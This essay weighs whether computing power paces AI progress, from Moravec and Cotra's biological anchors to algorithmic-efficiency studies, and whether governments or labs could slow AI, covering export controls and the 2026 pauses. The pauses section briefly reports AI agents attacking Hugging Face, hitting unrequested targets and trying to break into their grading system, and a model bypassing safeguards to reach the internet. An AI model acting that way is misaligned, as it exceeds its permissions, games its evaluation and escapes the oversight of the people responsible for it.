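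Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that the growth could continue to the end of the decade. It said growth might slow mainly because of a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy. A change in investors' mood looks like the most immediate risk after the losses of October 2026, because the forecast depends heavily on budgets. Developers need 400 times Grok 4's training compute to reach 2 × 10^29. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, they will get there in early 2029. If training budgets had stopped rising after Grok 4, they would get there in about 2042.

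## Is brain-scale hardware enough for human-level ability?

Brain-scale hardware is not enough by itself. In 2005, supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but nothing like a human mind ran on them. A machine as fast as a brain can run a mind only after somebody has designed or trained it, and training takes far more computing than running. But once researchers had methods that kept improving with more computing, the speed of progress depended largely on hardware.

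### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful in the thirty years before 1990, yet AI achieved little. Moravec, who argued that hardware was what mattered, explained this by saying that AI researchers never got that power. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Then funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A typical machine cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 a few years later, but still ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a machine of that speed cost only $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to their programs then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

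Programs' abilities rose at about the same time as computing power. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built letter-shape detectors at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. In 1996, a program that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

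Chess is Moravec's best evidence, because computer makers lent chess programmers their largest machines during the decades when other AI researchers had little computing power. The best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine rose ten-million-fold. That is roughly 80 rating points per doubling. Chess programs kept improving while the rest of AI stood still, as we'd expect if computing speed was the limit, although Moravec also credited "a handful of good ideas".

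The improvement after 1990 is weaker evidence because researchers also had better statistical methods and more data by then. The speech program Sphinx II, for example, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. Faster computers made such methods practical, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hardware and how much from the methods and data.

### Hanson's questions

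Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the computer that mattered was the median researcher's or the largest one any AI researcher could use. If it was the largest, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, big parallel computers.

Some researchers had used machines much larger than the median, but Moravec replied that these had hardly helped with programs like his. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of them, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

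Hanson also returned to his idea of giving all the computers to a few researchers. Even after the funding cut that Moravec feared, he pointed out, each survivor would have more than before, so by Moravec's logic progress should still speed up. Moravec answered with a small model:

1. There are 1,000 researchers. Each has a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves every year.
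2. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so each researcher has enough in year 20.
3. If ten researchers get all the computers, they have enough in year 14.

Moravec didn't believe that ten people could finish the work by then. He wrote that many discoveries depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials AI would take and how that work depended on people and machines. He argued that if adding researchers never reduced anyone's productivity, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

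By the end, Moravec was defending a more modest claim, that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, meaning that its growth set the speed of progress even though progress also needed other inputs. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Progress had tracked machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and "terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He hoped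 a growing robot industry would supply the knowledge.

Both men were partly right. Language models did need a huge amount of knowledge, and learning it from text took a huge amount of computing. But the text had to exist first, and somebody had to find a method of learning from it. Moravec expected a different method. He told another commenter, Anders Sandberg, that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots".

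### Running a mind and training one

The estimates of the brain in operations per second describe the speed needed to run a mind. Training is a separate job, which we measure in total operations. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a simple way to compare the two. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, then growing up takes

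10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

A machine would need only that many if it learned as efficiently as a child, and so far machines haven't. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from 300 billion tokens of text, which Cotra put at about 100 lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, needed 10,000 lifetimes of play.

In 2005, Blue Gene/L, the first supercomputer to pass the speed Moravec estimated was enough to run a mind, was still far too slow to produce one by today's methods. At its peak speed, it could do about 8 × 10^21 operations in a year. Training GPT-3 took at least 10^23, so Blue Gene/L would have needed twelve years or more, even if its programmers had known how to build GPT-3.

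### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula was

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. She set F at 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α are constants that describe how much data larger models need, so K × P^α is the number of training examples. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

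The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. If the model needs 10^13 examples, training takes 10^29 operations when each example takes one second, and 10^35 when each takes a million seconds, or about twelve days.

Cotra combined three versions of this formula with three other guesses. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists the weight she gave each of the six and its typical requirement with 2020 algorithms.

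| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
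| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures were far too low. The lifetime figure is well above 10^24 because she allowed for machines that learn much less efficiently than children. She gave the lifetime figure little weight, partly because several companies could already afford that much computing, or nearly that much, and none had produced a transformative model.

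She then assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending would grow to at most 1% of the largest economy. Her median date was about 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030.

### The 20-watt objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no comparison with biology can tell us when AI will arrive. He wrote that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at a given level of knowledge. We can plot the first but not the second, and we know almost nothing about the third. Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't tell us the third, because it would only show how much evolution needed using its own methods.

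Yudkowsky compared predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently.

The analogy is a good reason not to treat the brain's computing power as a threshold, but it goes too far if it implies that computing power is irrelevant to ability. Extra electricity doesn't make a program cleverer, but extra operations let it examine more chess moves or learn from more text.

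Cotra's defenders replied that her estimate was mainly useful as a soft upper limit. If one brute-force route to transformative AI becomes affordable in some year, people will probably take it or find a cheaper one first. Yudkowsky answered that the route might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone far past GPT-4, but they also use training methods that GPT-3 didn't, so their progress isn't a clean test of his prediction.

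In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) found that Cotra's forecast was close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had forecast. Together with longer training runs, this made effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold. With the corrected rates, a later version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

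So far, Cotra was right that AI would improve by scaling up known methods, while Yudkowsky was right that her forecast would misjudge how knowledge would grow and that 2050 was probably too late. The 2030 date is still a forecast, so it can't confirm that her anchors were right.

### What changed in 2012

The two gaming cards used to train AlexNet had a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of Blue Gene/L's. AlexNet's breakthrough in image recognition needed cheap hardware, a large collection of labelled photographs and some new techniques for training deep networks, but not a brain-scale machine.

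The basic method was decades old. Epoch AI observes that many of the designs behind modern AI became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. This is probably the best evidence for Moravec's view, because researchers had the ideas before they had the hardware.

The answer to Hanson's question has also changed. In 2012 the ordinary researcher's machine mattered most, but the leading models now come from the few companies with the largest machines. In 1998 Moravec speculated that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, and he expected commercial competition to find the best balance between machines and people.

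### Better algorithms or more computing?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same score, and their estimates vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, alongside fivefold growth in training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

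Because the two kinds of growth multiply, we can compare their shares using logarithms. The table combines the sixtyfold estimate with the same fivefold growth in computing.

| Estimate | Computing, per year | Algorithms, per year | Share due to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low | 5-fold | 2-fold | 70% |
| Figures in Alexander's review | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 54% |
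| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high | 5-fold | 6-fold | 47% |
| *The Closing Window*, high | 5-fold | 60-fold | 28% |

These shares assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from a 2024 estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

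The first experiment replaced a small modern language model's improvements with older techniques, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate increases gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together raised the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9, because the improvements overlapped.

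Then they compared two designs at different sizes. The older one, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time. The newer one, the Transformer, dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolation puts the gap at about 77-fold for training budgets typical of 2017, and wider for larger budgets.

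Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress implied that a pre-Transformer design could match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only about twice the computing. If the 77-fold gap is anywhere near right, he was correct to find that absurd.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both gains are larger at large scale. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a higher total for this work, 6,930-fold, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is again about 2.6-fold.

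If this is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress would have been worth little without bigger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI could then stop improving if computing power stopped growing, even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms. But researchers with a fixed budget might start looking for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

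The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusions depend on extrapolating to models thousands of times larger. The experiments also leave out gains from better data and stop in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Other measures show faster progress. The computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition has halved about every nine months, and Gundlach and colleagues themselves found threefold yearly gains in the cost-efficiency of running finished models. One critic argues that the 22,000-fold estimate could be ten times too high. The evidence supports a large role for computing but doesn't establish its precise share of the progress.

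### What the models of 2026 can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably.

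These are mostly software tasks with a clear way to score the result, and a 50% success rate means frequent failure. Many jobs depend on months of experience with particular people and projects, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks. He was right that the foothills would flood next, but computers mastered conversation before hand-eye coordination, and no robot yet cleans an unfamiliar kitchen as well as an ordinary adult.

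Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks closing the remaining gap will require a different method. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text won't reach human-level intelligence, because it doesn't learn a good enough model of the physical world to plan with. He proposes training systems to learn such a model largely from video and other sensory data. METR's results don't refute him, since they provide little evidence about physical skill, but they do show that the existing method has made a lot of progress without that change.

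Much of human-level ability doesn't require a brain's computing speed. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. With one multiplication and one addition for each of these, it does about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s when it writes 50 tokens a second. That is 3% of Moravec's figure for the brain and 0.3% of Carlsmith's. Kimi K2 can write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, though it isn't the most capable model. The rest of what a brain does, including seeing and moving, may need much more computation.

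Brain-scale speed was therefore not sufficient for human-level ability, and it doesn't seem necessary for much skilled mental work. Training modern AI did, however, require an enormous amount of computing. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the 10^24 operations in Cotra's estimate of a human upbringing. Since 2012, "pacing factor" has been a fair description of hardware, as long as we include the money spent on it and remember that the Transformer greatly increased what that money could achieve.

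This weakens the premise that capable software follows cheap hardware. The best software came after companies bought very expensive hardware to produce it. Moravec's $1,000 machine can run a model someone else trained, if the model fits in its memory. But the gaming card that reached his figure in 2025 would need about 160,000 years at full speed to repeat Grok 4's training.

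## Could people choose to stop?

Governments could probably slow the largest AI projects, because these need rare chips and enormous sites. Stopping cheap computers from getting faster would be much harder, and hardly anyone has proposed it. Spending on chips and data centres kept rising in 2026, even though the leading AI companies delayed some of their own work and Anthropic asked for a law that would slow its rivals too.

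### Why opposition might fail

Bostrom expected that resistance would not stop development before machines reached human level, partly because each step is profitable and none is a natural place to stop. A legislator who wanted to stop it would have to set a numerical limit. A machine 10% above that limit would be barely more dangerous than one 10% below it, but giving it up would cost its owner money.

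In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

De Garis thought that for about thirty years brain-like computers would be too useful to ban, because they would clean houses, teach children and do most of the world's work.

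Bostrom's point about stopping places is the easiest to answer, because people do set limits on gradual processes. In 1984 a British committee recommended that scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. An embryo of 15 days isn't very different from one of 13, but researchers in many countries kept to the limit. This was easy for most of that time, since before 2016 nobody had kept an embryo growing for much more than a week. A limit on computing would be harder to keep because it would cost people money from the first day.

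Vinge's argument depends on how close the "someone else" is. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. With that lead, American developers could all wait six weeks and still be ahead, but they would lose it if they waited two years, unless China waited too or something else held it back. Vinge also ruled out a ban by every government, but his only reason was the size of the advantage, which also gives a government reason to want a treaty that binds its rivals.

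De Garis was probably right that nobody would abolish such useful machines, but governments regulate plenty of useful things. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials. De Garis expected opposition to start with the owners of household robots, as they noticed each model getting cleverer. In 2026, some of the loudest calls for a slowdown came instead from the heads of the companies building the most capable systems.

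Bostrom thought strong opposition might arise once machines neared human level, since people might see a threat to the supremacy or survival of their species. But he thought development might continue anyway, because some people wouldn't mind machines gradually displacing humans, and others would want the profit or the new abilities enough to prevent or defeat a ban.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejects the idea of people surrendering their free will to AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ruxandra Teslo as saying that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

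### Does Moore's law drive people, or do people drive it?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can is a clear example. Few historians of technology think this way, according to *Technology and the Production of Difference*, though the view is more common outside universities. Most of these historians favour some form of social construction, the view that people's interests and politics shape the machines they build.

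Moore's law is an awkward case for these historians. Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, suggested that the emperor of social construction might have no clothes. IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, a later post apparently also by Ceruzzi, says historians find the law "unnerving" because none of the upheavals in politics, culture and science since 1960 showed up in the curve of chip density. The post quotes the historian Tom Misa's reply that technical change is "a contingent construction shaped by political forces". Its writer adds that he didn't really believe the line about the emperor and had meant to provoke.

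The curve's steadiness over decades is weaker evidence for determinism than it looks. The protesters of the 1960s weren't trying to change the number of transistors on a chip, so their failure to change it is little evidence of what a deliberate attempt would do. Politics mattered a lot where it affected the industry directly. The Soviet Union had able engineers and strong military reasons to make good chips. But its planners chose around 1970 to copy Western computers, and the country fell years behind, though this didn't slow anybody else down.

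The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained how a trend can be steady without being automatic. Like Moore himself, he called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

MacKenzie's earlier research on inertial navigation, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a vehicle's position without any outside signal, provides a useful contrast. Missile designers kept making these systems more accurate because the armed forces wanted to hit smaller targets. Airlines bought similar equipment based on the same physics, but once it was good enough to get an aircraft across an ocean, they wanted reliability and lower costs instead, so accuracy levelled off.

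Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, made the related criticism that Moore's law began as a way to express technological determinism and turned into economic determinism, the belief that people would buy computers because they would be ridiculously cheap (reposted to a mailing list by citta437, 2008). Misa (2019) looks for a middle ground, in which an era's economic and political structures favour some technologies over others, and applies it to Moore's law between 1975 and 2005.

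If MacKenzie is right that people sustain Moore's law, it still doesn't follow that any one of them can end it. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too, even if it would prefer that they all stop. If each company would slow down once it knew the others had, they mainly need a way to check on one another. But somebody has to enforce the slowdown if a company would secretly race ahead instead.

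### Three technologies that people held back

Airliners got faster for half a century and then stopped, and most passengers today fly at about the speed of the first jet airliners. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after a campaign against its cost and sonic boom, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only their national airlines flew it in regular service for long, and it retired in 2003.

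This case resembles Moore's law in one respect, since people in 1965 could easily have extrapolated the rise in aircraft speed and been wrong. But supersonic flight was a poor business. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, so few airlines could have made money from the flights the ban prevented. Faster computers have usually paid for themselves. The ban also depended on continued political support, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove it.

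Human cloning is a better example of restraint by principle. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The technical obstacles have shrunk in that time, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Restraint has held even though the work needs only a good laboratory and a government would struggle to watch every place where someone could try.

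But the motive to clone people was weak. The monkey experiment produced two healthy animals from 79 implanted embryos, a failure rate that few parents or doctors would accept. A country that clones people also gains no advantage over one that doesn't. The closest anyone came to breaking the principle was in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race to edit babies followed. A company or army with better AI may gain a large advantage over its rivals, so the same kind of principle would be much harder to uphold.

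Of the three technologies, nuclear weapons were the one countries had the strongest motive to develop. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries make in large plants with specialised equipment. Inspectors and satellites can usually find these plants, although Iran kept two enrichment sites secret for years.

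Large data centres resemble uranium plants in size, cost and dependence on a few suppliers, but they have millions of ordinary customers. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium knows roughly what it is for, but can't tell from a building with 100,000 AI chips whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The nuclear case also shows the limits of this kind of restraint. Treaties kept down the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads.

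### Gaming cards and giant data centres

A government that wanted to limit computing would find it much easier to restrict the largest data centres than gaming cards. These data centres are big enough to see from space, need as much electricity as a city, and depend on a handful of chip and equipment makers. Nobody could find all the gaming cards that match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and their owners would resist giving them up.

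Pooling gaming cards to get around a limit on data centres would be hard to hide at the scale needed to train a model like Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A card with a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s, running at 20% of that speed, does about 3 × 10^20 operations in six months, so matching Grok 4 in that time would take about 1.6 million cards. They would cost more than $3 billion and draw about 900 megawatts, at 575 watts each. The card is faster with 16-bit numbers, which might halve these figures, but slow internet links between scattered cards would waste much of that gain.

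Better software would gradually undo this protection. If it keeps cutting the computing needed for a given result by two thirds every year, a model as good as Grok 4 would need 1/243 as much computing after five years. That is about 6,500 cards and less than 4 megawatts, even if the cards didn't improve. A government would have to lower its limit every year or slow the research behind the better software. A limit on large machines might slow that research somewhat, since researchers need computing power for their experiments.

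A limit on training also cannot recall a finished model. Anyone can download Kimi K2's parameters, and a copy works as well as the original. To keep a low-cost model from spreading, people would have to act before someone trains and releases it.

### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt so far to keep computing power from willing buyers, and two administrations have continued it despite the seller's objections.

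The controls have had a real effect. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories have to print advanced chips with older equipment, at higher cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose dataset ran to early 2025, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power it counted and China about 15%. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had plenty of money, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

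Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with US export rules, and the US government then restricted some of those too. After it restricted one of them, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. So a government can override the interests of even a very rich chip company.

The US government did not override Nvidia's interests for long, though. By August 2025 the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it promised to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case. China's government discouraged its companies from buying the H20 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

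There were also ways around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is nearly nine times the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but only about 2% of the world's stock at the time. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centres as well as on chip exports.

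DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still produced models only months behind the American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first set of rules. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it hadn't yet made a working chip.

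Export controls show that governments can affect who gets the most advanced chips, at least for some years, but they are a poor test of whether governments could slow the growth of computing as a whole. For much of this period Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so a chip that didn't go to China could go to another buyer. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 with the controls in place. Washington also wanted the controls to keep the United States ahead, and Vinge thought that motive would defeat any ban.

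### The pauses of 2026

The idea of slowing down spread quickly after a security failure in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to break into the system that graded their work. An open letter that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave the idea its name. By 19 August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when the rules require all drivers to slow down and not overtake. But Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

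In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that current models showed a great deal about what could go wrong, and that "an extra year or two" would let safety research catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with China.

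Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

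President Trump did not want a slowdown. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It supports some of the checking Amodei wanted, but a company can sign it and develop AI as fast as before.

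On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law on frontier AI, and Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and continued its smaller-scale research.

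These pauses count against the simplest version of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. De Garis's imaginary chip company probably goes bankrupt when a rival gets six months ahead, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays while competing directly with each other. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before its announcement, and its share price rose 16% that day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Other good news arrived the same day, including a broker's favourable rating, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't panic.

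But the delays were short. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop. He had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer to the truth.

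A rough calculation supports his complaint about the voluntary promise. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models come between runaway self-improvement and extremely dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. The law Amodei proposes would start with waits of 60 to 90 days, which add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations, about the extra time he had asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

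So nearly all the effect would have to come from the law. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as wanting shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

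If both companies mean what they say, each would slow down once it was sure the others had too, and outside evaluators would solve much of the problem. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also suggests measuring a model's ability by how well the model predicts text, which is hard to compare because each lab calculates it differently. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead pushes others to race as well. A joint slowdown might also be illegal, since competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to provide limited exemptions.

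Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, which is close to Vinge's argument. In the same essay, Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, a claim no determinist would accept. The two positions are compatible if AI is bound to arrive but people can influence when and how.

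They also explain why he wants export controls along with a slowdown. By his reasoning, if China is about seven months behind, American companies can't safely take an extra year or two unless China agrees to slow down or can't get enough chips to catch up. Whether Congress will pass such a law is unclear. Lotz reported that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

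### Slower models, more chips

All these proposals concern the training or use of AI models. None of the companies offered to buy fewer chips. Amodei considered legal limits on the computing power that developers use, but preferred to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could delay a dangerous model for years without slowing the growth of computing.

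Labs can use chips that aren't training a new model to answer customers' questions or run smaller experiments. At the end of October, seven weeks after the labs endorsed a slower pace, the four largest buyers of data centres still planned to spend about as much in 2026 as they had planned in the spring. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, enough to pay for about two gigawatts of data centres by Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs.

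A long pause could eventually reduce demand for chips, because investors are paying for data centres in the hope of selling better models. But a pause of a few weeks has little effect on contracts that run for years. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of those chips, disagrees with calls to slow down. UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

If developers kept buying chips during a pause, they would return to training with larger machines. The computing available for the largest training run has grown fivefold a year in recent years, and at that rate it would grow about 20% during a six-week pause. If every developer stopped training for a year while the world's stock of AI chips tripled again, the first new models could be much larger than the last ones before the pause. The world would gain a year for safety research but then face a bigger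 jump in AI ability.
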